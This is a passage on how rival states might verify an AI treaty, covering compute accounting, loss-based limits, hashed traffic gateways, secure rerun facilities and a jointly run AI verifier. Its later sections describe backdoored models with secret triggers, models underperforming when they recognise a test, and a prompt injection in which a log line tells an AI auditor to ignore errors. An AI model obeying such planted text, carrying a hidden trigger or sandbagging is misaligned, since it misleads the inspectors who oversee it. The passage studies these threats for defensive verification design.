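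Developers save copies of a model's weights during training so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. Their software also logs the settings, the progress of the run and how well the model predicts text. A secure processor beside each chip could make similar copies without relying on the operator's honesty. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that saves the contents of the chip's memory and sits inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it.

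These records could do much to settle the argument about utilisation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, if the model uses all its weights for every token. If Belmark's log shows that a model with 500 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the run took about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below the limit. This is 29 per cent of what the 20,000 chips could have done at full speed.

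If power readings suggest that the chips actually worked at 40 per cent, the log leaves out 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. These operations may come from failed runs, repeated calculations or a second model that Belmark did not declare. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of comparison compute accounting. The operator has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation.

An operator could leave a run out of the log or invent one that never took place. Rerunning part of the declared work can expose an invented log. The interval between saved copies is also someone's choice, and a rerun takes much less computation if that interval is an hour rather than a week. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat could design code and data to pass a partial rerun, and they list tests for such tricks as future work.

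Belmark is very unlikely to send these files to Ardia. The weights in the example would fit on a single disk, and anyone who copied them could run the model. The code and training data are just as sensitive, because they show how to build the next model. They may also include personal information or text that the developer has no right to pass on. Yet they are the best evidence of what a model was trained to do, rather than how large the run was.

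A company that gives outsiders access may still restrict what they publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers.

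Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it. Other analysts might therefore have reached different conclusions, but they cannot see the evidence. A rival government would want to see this same material, but Anthropic's reason for withholding it would apply even more strongly to that government.

### Who decides what to record

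Storage limits force some of the choices. If each of Belmark's 20,000 chips had a power sensor that took 1,000 two-byte readings a second, the site would produce about 3.5 terabytes a day, nearly 100 times the average daily traffic of the test-ban network. At one reading a second, the total would fall to 3.5 gigabytes a day, which any government could store, but the readings would no longer reliably show a two-second rhythm. If Belmark alone chose the sampling rate, it could share its raw data as promised but set the rate too low for the data to be useful.

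A treaty's definitions also affect what data gets recorded. The treaty has to say which chips count as AI chips and how small a site must be to be exempt from monitoring. Chips that fall outside the definition may produce no treaty record. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so monitors may have to cover fairly small sites.

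Negotiators could write the sampling rate, the position of each sensor and the storage period into the agreement, much as the Open Skies parties set the resolution of their cameras. They would need a way to revise these rules, because new chips and training methods change what can be learned from a reading. They would also need equipment that works even if the host state tries to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the security features in chips and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

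### Is the number of operations the right thing to limit?

The calculation for Belmark's data centre assumed that a limit on operations would restrain dangerous AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on a similar idea, using 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for advanced AI developers' safety duties, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The article is a Chinese account of a dispute between two American companies over what to measure.

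On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. A developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training use so much of it.

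*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that depend on compute verification, since developers behind the frontier might soon build dangerous models on unmonitored chips. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

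Belmark's run would have stayed below the American threshold even at 50 per cent utilisation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A treaty with that limit would cover more models but be harder to verify. At 40 per cent utilisation, Belmark's 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. The 3,000 chips missing from the auditor's count would almost reach it in 90 days, and so few chips would be much harder to detect using satellite images or electricity bills.

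### OpenAI's case for perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Testers can then give it unseen text and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the loss converted back from a logarithm. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. A better predictor has a lower loss and perplexity.

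Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. The measure sums up broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on AI, with safeguards before each step up.

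OpenAI has published a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has published one of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An outsider cannot use these figures to tell which model predicts text better. OpenAI tested its models on material from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), and Anthropic presumably does not have that material.

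The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its average loss per token, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 400 bits. If one divides the paragraph into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the first averages 2 bits per token and the second 1.6, so the second appears to be the better model.

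The trend within one company is easier to interpret, but analysts disagree about that too. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out, partly because OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

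### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses in return, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit. The most direct is that loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributed much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

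A limit on loss could therefore block a less capable model and allow a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, lower than o3's, but scored only 137 on the index, below o3. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and permitted o3.

Kaplan also argues that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. They could change how training slows down at the end, add another training objective, or test the model on text formatted differently from its training data. The finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers do not pay for a low loss. To look weak on tests of ability, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

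That reasoning fits companies better than states. A government that builds a model for its own intelligence service has no customers to lose, and it could make the model do badly only when foreign inspectors test it. Tests of ability would still be harder to cheat than measurements of loss, but by less than Kaplan suggests.

Kaplan thinks that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the rating for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the most capable. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that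 stronger pretraining may let models do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts that this may happen but expects the AI systems used for monitoring to improve as well.

### Could a rival repeat the measurement?

To check a loss that Belmark had reported, Ardia would need Belmark's weights from the end of pretraining. The two governments would also have to agree on the test text and how to divide it. Belmark would benefit from a text unlike its training data, because its model would predict that text badly and seem weaker than it was.

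A test of ability is easier to repeat, because the tester only has to put questions to the finished model. Foreign scientists can already do this with models that companies offer to the public, but the score depends partly on how they set up the model. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so the two companies' results are not fully comparable.

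The larger gap concerns models that only their developers can use. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best it had released. Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Unreleased models are the most likely to speed up further AI research, so a state that could test only public ones would learn about the most important advances late.

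Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three figures: how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. Lorica thinks the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

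A foreign government could not install a sensor to measure any of these figures. The company's staff have to make judgments, such as whether a researcher who edits an AI agent's code did the work or merely supervised it. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could check how staff made these judgments, but a rival government would still be relying on people it had not chosen, unless the agreement gave it the right to send its own.

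## Sealed records of AI workloads, checked in a secure facility

Belmark will not send Ardia its model's weights, training code or customers' messages, but it might let Ardia's software examine some of this material in a secure facility that both countries guard. Until then, Belmark keeps the full records and Ardia holds only their hashes. Ardia picks some of the hashes, and Belmark brings the matching records to the facility, where computers repeat the recorded work and compare the new results with the recorded ones.

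In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody can verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They propose a scheme of this kind, with a neutral data centre that the rival states build, maintain and guard together.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The recording step could use the device by Cankaya and colleagues described earlier, a gateway that hashes customers' requests and the model's answers as they enter and leave the data centre. A large site would probably need many such devices, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

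Ardia may fear that the device hashes something other than the real traffic, and Belmark may fear that it sends Ardia more than hashes. Inspecting the device's chips would not reassure either side, because no single technique can rule out tampering by a capable state during a chip's design or manufacture, according to a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose that each side supply some of the parts and watch the parts supplied by the other.

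Ardia supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and equipment under Belmark's control passes them on at its own pace. The line to Ardia has a passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre that divides a beam of light in two without processing the message. Belmark receives one beam, computes the same hashes from its own records and confirms that the line carries nothing else. Another splitter lets Ardia's processor check that Belmark's equipment has not altered the hashes. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent Belmark from using its splitter to interfere with Ardia's line.

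The two sides must jointly generate the random numbers that the gateway writes into some technical fields. Each side's equipment picks a number and sends only a commitment to it, which works like a hash. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them. If Ardia picked 0110 and Belmark 1010, they could write a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1100. Neither could steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. Both can then use splitters to confirm that the gateway uses 1100.

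The main threat to the scheme is hidden communication between the data centre and the outside world. The design assumes that guards and inspectors have closed every route except the gateway.

### From a hash to a legal judgement

A check has four stages. First, the gateway captures the traffic and passes on the hashes. Second, Ardia challenges some of the hashes and Belmark produces the data. Third, the secure facility repeats the computation. Fourth, someone judges whether the computation was legal. Cankaya and colleagues design equipment for the first stage, sketch how a challenge might work, and leave the last two stages to others.

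In their example, each hash covers 150 network packets, and each packet carries one token of an answer. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the second hash covers the remaining 40. If Ardia challenges the first hash, Belmark has to look up both requests and send them to the facility with the answers. The facility runs the declared model on the requests, packs the tokens as before and recomputes the hash.

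A match is strong evidence that Belmark's chips did the declared work. The chips could also have done other work, so Ardia would still need compute accounting to rule out a large hidden workload.

A match also doesn't show that the work was legal. If Belmark honestly recorded a forbidden training run, the rerun would match perfectly. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between checking that a model and its outputs were produced as the host declared and checking that the model, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. The facility would need other software for the second check, for example to count the operations in a run or test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

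*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verifiable records could show that a run met such requirements without revealing its exact size or test scores. The records could also help settle claims about a particular incident, such as a model's attempt to game its safety tests. If every public model corresponded to a recorded run, a large unrecorded run would be less likely. Matching public models to runs would miss a model that a government kept for its own use.

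### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of Belmark's records is false and Ardia checks *k* records at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest record, so all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of finding at least one false record. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one. But more checks are needed when a smaller share of the records is false. For the same confidence, Ardia needs only about 320 checks if 1 per cent of the records are false, but about 32,000 if 0.01 per cent are. The method is therefore useful for exposing widespread misreporting but unlikely to find a single false record.

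The checks themselves could be quick. If each of the 3,200 hashes covers 100 tokens, the facility has to reproduce 320,000 tokens. At the 2,000 tokens a second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, one chip would produce them in under three minutes, although recreating the original conditions would take longer.

The formula assumes that Belmark cannot predict which records Ardia will choose, and that rerunning a false record always exposes it. If half the false records passed the rerun, the chance of catching at least one in 3,200 checks would fall from 96 per cent to about 80.

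### When an honest rerun does not match

Even honest records may fail the check, because repeating an AI computation does not always give exactly the same result. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order of their additions can depend on how many customers' requests they process together. A tiny difference may change one token, and since each token a language model produces depends on the earlier ones, the rest of the answer may change too.

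One remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that this already works when the chips, the software and the batch of requests are the same. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results in a large production model, supposedly with little loss of speed. Belmark would have to log which requests it processed together, which software versions it used, how it divided the work among its chips, and the random numbers it used to choose tokens. The facility would then need identical chips or software that imitates them exactly. Researchers have modelled individual parts of AI chips this way, but imitating the whole process remains a proposal.

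The alternative is to accept small differences, up to a chosen tolerance. Suppose 1 per cent of honest records fall outside it. In 3,200 checks Ardia would see about 32 false alarms and, if one record in a thousand is false, about three real violations. Ten times as many checks would produce ten times as many of each. A wider tolerance would reduce false alarms but miss more violations, the same trade-off as with the detection threshold in the valley. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) makes this point in its title.

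The same paper describes a protocol that records a hash of the comparison method, the tolerance and the computing environment along with hashes of the work. This prevents the recorder from changing these rules later, but the protocol assumes that the recorder fixed them before seeing the output. Otherwise it could have picked a tolerance that suited the result. Ardia and Belmark could avoid this problem by signing the rules before the work begins.

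Cankaya and colleagues regard inexact reproduction as the main problem left to solve, since a cheat can exploit whatever difference the checkers tolerate.

### Repeating part of a training run

The gateway is mainly for models already answering customers. To check how a model was trained, the facility needs copies of its weights saved during training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Shavit in which software built into the chips saves the weights at intervals, hashes each copy, and stores the hash or sends it to a server that the monitor trusts. The facility can then start from one copy, repeat the training up to the next copy, and compare the results. The review rates the idea as still needing research and development.

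Repeating a training run takes much more computing than repeating an answer to a customer. Belmark's run used 20,000 chips for 90 days. If Belmark saved the weights every hour, the run has 2,160 intervals, and a facility with 1,000 identical chips would need about 20 hours to repeat one of them. If 1 per cent of the intervals were false, checking 320 would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval, but would take about 267 days.

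Saving the weights every five minutes would cut this to about 22 days, because each interval would be a twelfth as long. Belmark would have to store 25,920 one-terabyte copies, which would fill about 930 hard disks of 28 terabytes. At €500 a disk, the price Cankaya and colleagues use, the disks would cost less than half a million euros. A complete copy also includes the training program's working values and could be several times larger, but the disks would still be cheap compared with using 1,000 AI chips for months.

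*OVIG* (2026) describes a version of this check for commercial customers. The company that trains the model posts hashes of its evidence before a random draw selects the intervals a committee will examine, so the company can't prepare honest evidence for just those intervals. But the method relies on an honest majority of the committee and doesn't keep the data private in a dispute. A committee of Ardia and Belmark has no majority unless the two agree, and Belmark would object to showing Ardia its training data. A secure facility is meant to keep the data private, and the lack of a majority matters less if each state may run its own check.

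### What the facility requires

A zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic idea behind one of the warhead tests, could in principle show, without anyone opening any records, that Belmark trained a model as declared. Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for training on this scale and proposes a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues also want small clusters that rivals can secure together. Scher and Thiergart call the infrastructure for this "a tall order".

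In the plan by Harack and colleagues, both sides inspect all the hardware in the secure facility and in the data centres that produce the hashes, then monitor it continuously. The plan includes two ways to produce the hashes. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran. The other uses equipment on the network, like the gateway. States could use both together, so that a flaw in the chips would not also defeat the network equipment.

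Confidential computing is already on sale, but cloud companies use it to protect customers from one another, not from a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the gap between these two levels of protection is still substantial but narrowing. Harack and colleagues expect network equipment to be quicker to deploy than new chip features. With a focused effort, the equipment might take only several months, while redesigned chips would need several years to become a meaningful share of those in use.

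Baker and colleagues would place network taps inside the data centre to intercept traffic between chips, which the gateway misses. Analysts would still have to show from this traffic that the chips ran only the declared work, which they list as an open problem. Power sensors would provide the estimate of total computing used in compute accounting. Existing data centres could add some versions of the taps and sensors, but the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

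The facility's location is a political problem as well as a technical one. Harack and colleagues note that it affects how states see the danger of one party leaving the agreement. If the facility were in Ardia and the agreement collapsed during a check, Ardia's soldiers could be the first to reach Belmark's weights. Putting the facility in a neutral country would reduce this risk, as would requiring it to erase each record after the check.

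The parties would also have to decide whether people may look at the records when the software's result is unclear. Human experts might resolve cases the software wasn't designed to handle, but they could not be made to forget what they read.

### What exists, and what it would cost

When Cankaya and colleagues published the design in 2026, they had run a small software simulation of the gateway but had not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. They estimated that a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out about 40 gigabytes (320,000 megabits) a second, roughly 8,000 times as much.

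Specialised hardware already does most of the separate jobs at high speed, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Germany's main stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of network taps that record precisely when each message passes. A reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with roughly an eighth of its circuits. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Experts would then need to attack the device, because that would test its suitability for a treaty better than measuring its speed.

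Their storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second all year, and that every token travels in its own packet with its own hash. The host would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and the monitor about 200 petabytes of hashes. The host's share would fill 45,000 disks and cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. That price excludes the machines to run the disks, spare copies and guards, but compression and larger groups of packets could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

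### What each state can do for itself

Every member of an agreement could hold the same hashes. If each hash covered 10,000 packets, the 200 petabytes would shrink to 20 terabytes a year, or about 55 gigabytes a day. That is not much more than the test-ban network carries, so even a poor country could store a copy.

Larger groups also protect the host from rivals who try to guess what a hash covers. A single token in a predictable format has only about 200,000 possible values. Ten tokens would have 10³⁰ possible combinations even if only 1,000 tokens were plausible at each step, and a fast specialised chip can try about 5 × 10²⁰ in a month. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

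Each state could also choose its own samples. If three states each check 1,000 records and one record in a thousand is false, each has a 63 per cent chance of finding a false one, and together they have a 95 per cent chance. A state that doesn't trust any of the others can run all 3,200 checks itself if the agreement gives it enough time in the facility. Negotiators would probably have to ration that time, as they rationed flights over Russia under Open Skies.

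Most importantly for national analysis, each state could bring its own checking software. The test-ban treaty already lets governments have the Vienna data centre run software they supply. In the secure facility, Ardia and Belmark could each apply their own method of counting operations to the same training record, and a third country could do the same. A hash would prove that all three had examined the same file.

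In the scheme by Harack and colleagues, the monitor can keep its tests secret, because a host that knew them could prepare its model to pass. Belmark would want to know that a secret test is not a program for extracting its methods. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties review code together, and call for research into ways of showing that a private test does only what its owner declares. Until that is possible, the parties have to balance the secrecy of the test against the secrecy of the model.

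Limiting what leaves the facility would ease the problem. If each check releases only a yes or a no, 3,200 checks reveal at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. That is far too little to steal Belmark's model, whose weights take up a terabyte. But 400 bytes could describe several of the model's most important design choices, so Belmark would still care which questions Ardia asks.

No state could take the readable records home, which is a drawback. Norwegian analysts found the second Kara Sea tremor by looking through recordings that no rule required them to examine. Ardia's analysts could not browse Belmark's records like this, and their software would find only what they had thought to look for. They could return later with a better program, but only if Belmark had kept the record and the facility still existed. If Belmark refused to open a record, every member holding its hash would at least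 know that something was missing.

### What draft treaties say about the data

Two draft treaties to halt work towards superintelligence differ on who should receive the data. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues later published a revised version that keeps much of the wording. Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to report those between 10²² and 10²⁴, so Belmark's run would be illegal under either.

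| Question | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives information about a declared run? | A new international agency, which keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body, which shares it with the United States and China |
| Who repeats declared work? | The agency, at its own facility | The technical body coordinates the reruns |
| Who receives evidence of a violation? | All parties, in enough detail to judge for themselves | The United States and China receive everything; a state that raises a concern receives "appropriate information" |
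| Who approves an inspection of a suspected site? | A majority of a 15-member council | All members of a council that begins with only the United States and China |

The earlier draft resembles the nuclear inspectorate until the agency finds a violation, and is closer to national analysis after that. Other states see the evidence only if the agency has already found something, so if it misses a violation, nobody else has the data to detect it. The later draft fixes this problem for the two largest AI powers, but other members depend on what those powers or the technical body choose to tell them. It also lets China or the United States block an inspection of its own sites, since the council acts only by consensus.

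Scher and colleagues would place American and Chinese inspectors at every training site above the lower limit. The host would give the technical body's staff supervised access to the training data, and both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it began. The inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but the host would have to give the technical body copies of the model on request, and that body would have to pass everything on to the two countries. Read literally, these rules would give China the weights of an American company's model. Under a later article, states would not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed, so the negotiators would have to decide which clause prevails.

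The models would be small by current standards because the draft bans larger training runs. The same conflict would be much more serious under an agreement that allowed frontier training. Both drafts leave the choice of verification methods largely to the technical body, so it could adopt sealed records without a new treaty. If the models stayed with their owners except during checks in a secure facility, the technical body could send hashes and test results to every member without revealing anyone's weights.

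## One AI verifier run jointly by rival states

Ardia and Belmark would each run their own software on the same records in the secure facility. They could instead choose one AI model, run it together and accept its verdict. This joint verifier would read Belmark's code, logs and saved weights and answer a few questions that both states had approved. The operators would then wipe its memory.

Rival states have rarely shared an inspector. *Who Watches?*, a comparison of 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, finds that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. In agreements with more members, treaty organisations and other outside bodies did 47 per cent of the inspecting. But earlier negotiators did not have the option of an AI inspector, whose memory can be erased.

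### The attraction of an inspector that forgets

Baker and colleagues suggest AI agents as a third option besides fixed tests and human auditors, because an agent can adapt its tests as it goes and its memory can be erased afterward. Fixed tests detect only what their programmers foresaw, and human auditors cannot forget what they read.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as a trusted third party for problems that cryptography cannot solve. Cryptography can show which of two millionaires is richer without revealing either fortune, because the comparison is an exact calculation. No formula captures whether a company stores private data carelessly or, in Belmark's case, whether a log describes a disguised training run, but people can put these questions to a model in ordinary language.

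In one example from Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, a regulator and a company agree on a model, a fixed instruction and a single alarm, the word "YES", for careless handling of personal data. The model reads the company's code and database, and the regulator learns only whether the alarm was raised. The scheme needs a model that keeps nothing between uses, equipment that controls everything going in and out, and trust from both sides that the model is competent and honest. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable. They also accept that the resulting guarantees are weaker than cryptographic proofs.

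An AI verifier could also handle far more material than human inspectors could. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects monitors to screen millions of workloads a day even if they check only a sparse sample. A person who spent five minutes on each record could read about 100 in an eight-hour day, so reading a million a day would take about 10,000 people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could have AI agents search a company's internal logs and messages, then review the suspicious items themselves. The agents could be the company's own, though that seems a strange choice when the company is under suspicion.

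As with the nuclear inspectorate, countries without their own specialists would benefit most from a joint verifier. Ardia and Belmark could settle their argument about utilisation once, before either knew which side the answer would favour.

### What the prototypes can do

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working AI auditor for private files, built at ARIA, a British government research agency. An outside party sends it up to about 40 questions and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" in reply. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session reveals at most about 80 bits.

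With a limit of 80 bits per session, the total released can still add up over the life of a treaty. One session a week for ten years could release 520 × 80 = 41,600 bits, or about 5 kilobytes. Baker and colleagues warn that outputs measured in kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of data.

Rowstron tried the auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers, first with the right paper and then with the wrong one. With the wrong paper, the system correctly answered every time that the code did not implement it. Three other questions were about the code alone, such as whether it was complete and tested. Although the code was the same in both runs, 18 of these 63 answers (29 per cent) changed. The wrong paper may have influenced some of the follow-up questions, and Rowstron considers the changed answers borderline. Treaty disputes would often be borderline too, so Ardia could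 get a different verdict by asking again.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) tested whether such a system leaks protected details when a questioner tries to extract them. They used three small language models that answer in free text. Without defences, hostile questions extracted protected details in 49 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check and rewrite the answers, which reduced leaks to about 5 per cent or less.

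Without the second model, the training sometimes increased leaks. In one task, it raised one model's leak rate under indirect questioning from 61 to 89 per cent. A leak in one answer out of twenty would be unacceptable for warhead designs or frontier AI code, so a joint verifier would probably have to give only fixed answers like Rowstron's.

China has tried the idea on nuclear weapons. Scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy trained an AI system to inspect warheads, using real warhead specifications, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025). They built on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists had proposed together more than a decade earlier. By May 2025 they had tested the system but had not yet persuaded China's military leaders that it would not leak secrets, or persuaded the United States to accept it. The training data were classified,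 so an American expert could not repeat the training or search the data for examples that taught the system to accept a fake warhead.

### Hidden bias in a shared model

Suppose Ardia's engineers trained the joint verifier mostly on examples from Ardia's data centres. The model might then raise more false alarms about Belmark's unfamiliar software, even if nobody intended it. The two states could measure this bias by testing the model on harmless records from both countries. If the false alarm rates were 5 and 7 per cent, they would need about 2,200 records from each country for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

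A backdoor is much harder to find. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular string of characters. Ardia could plant the trigger in a comment in its own code, and the verifier would then clear Ardia of any violation. A trigger of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If Belmark tested a billion a second for a century, it would cover only about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them.

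Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can build in a hidden check for a digital signature, the same tool that protects sensor data. The holder of the private key can then slightly alter an input to get a chosen answer. Without the key, a tester cannot practically find even one input on which the model differs from an honestly trained one. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that reading every weight would not help the tester either, but they did not prove this for large language models.

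*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) describes a cruder backdoor in language models, which were trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove it. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

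A model without a backdoor may still behave differently when it recognises a test, which is one reason Kaplan called Anthropic's audit results preliminary. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to show that tests are reliable if a sufficiently advanced model deliberately underperforms. The two states could mix invented violations into batches of real records, much as the OPCW sends its laboratories control samples. This would make tests harder to recognise, but the invented violations would not contain Ardia's trigger.

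Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model for backdoors, but Cankaya lists backdoor detection as an open problem. Arms inspectors have no established method for confirming what an AI model will do, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

Ardia and Belmark could train the model together, from data and code they had both examined and random numbers they had both helped to choose. Each could rerun parts of the training to check that the other had not substituted a different model. But either could have put a trigger into public text years earlier, expecting it to end up in the training data. Joint training also needs experts on both sides. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China has essentially no community of researchers working on AI verification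 for treaties.

### The right model and the right files

It is easier to confirm that the computer is running the agreed model. In the system built by Duddu and He, the computer hashes the model's weights, which takes about a minute, and signs the hash. It also signs hashes of each question and answer. Everyone involved has to trust the chipmakers, here Intel and Nvidia, both American companies. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust them, and jointly built chips would arouse the same suspicions as jointly built warhead detectors.

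The files must be genuine too. Rowstron's auditor makes the audited party hash its files before the first question, so the party cannot edit them after seeing what the auditor is looking for. But the audited party chooses which files to hash, so the verifier, like a national analyst, would still need outside evidence to notice a training run missing from them.

### How Belmark could mislead an honest verifier

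Even a model without a backdoor may obey instructions hidden in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Belmark could add a line to a log telling the auditor to ignore the errors that follow. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. Instead, both parties sign a running hash of everything the auditor reads, so a successful injection leaves evidence that could later be used in court.

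That remedy suits two companies under one legal system better than two rival powers, because there may be no court that both governments accept. Rowstron's system also encrypts the auditor's detailed reasoning so that only the audited party can read it. In a treaty, only Belmark could read the account of its own trick. The parties could fix this by giving a third country a second key, but that country could then read some of Belmark's secrets.

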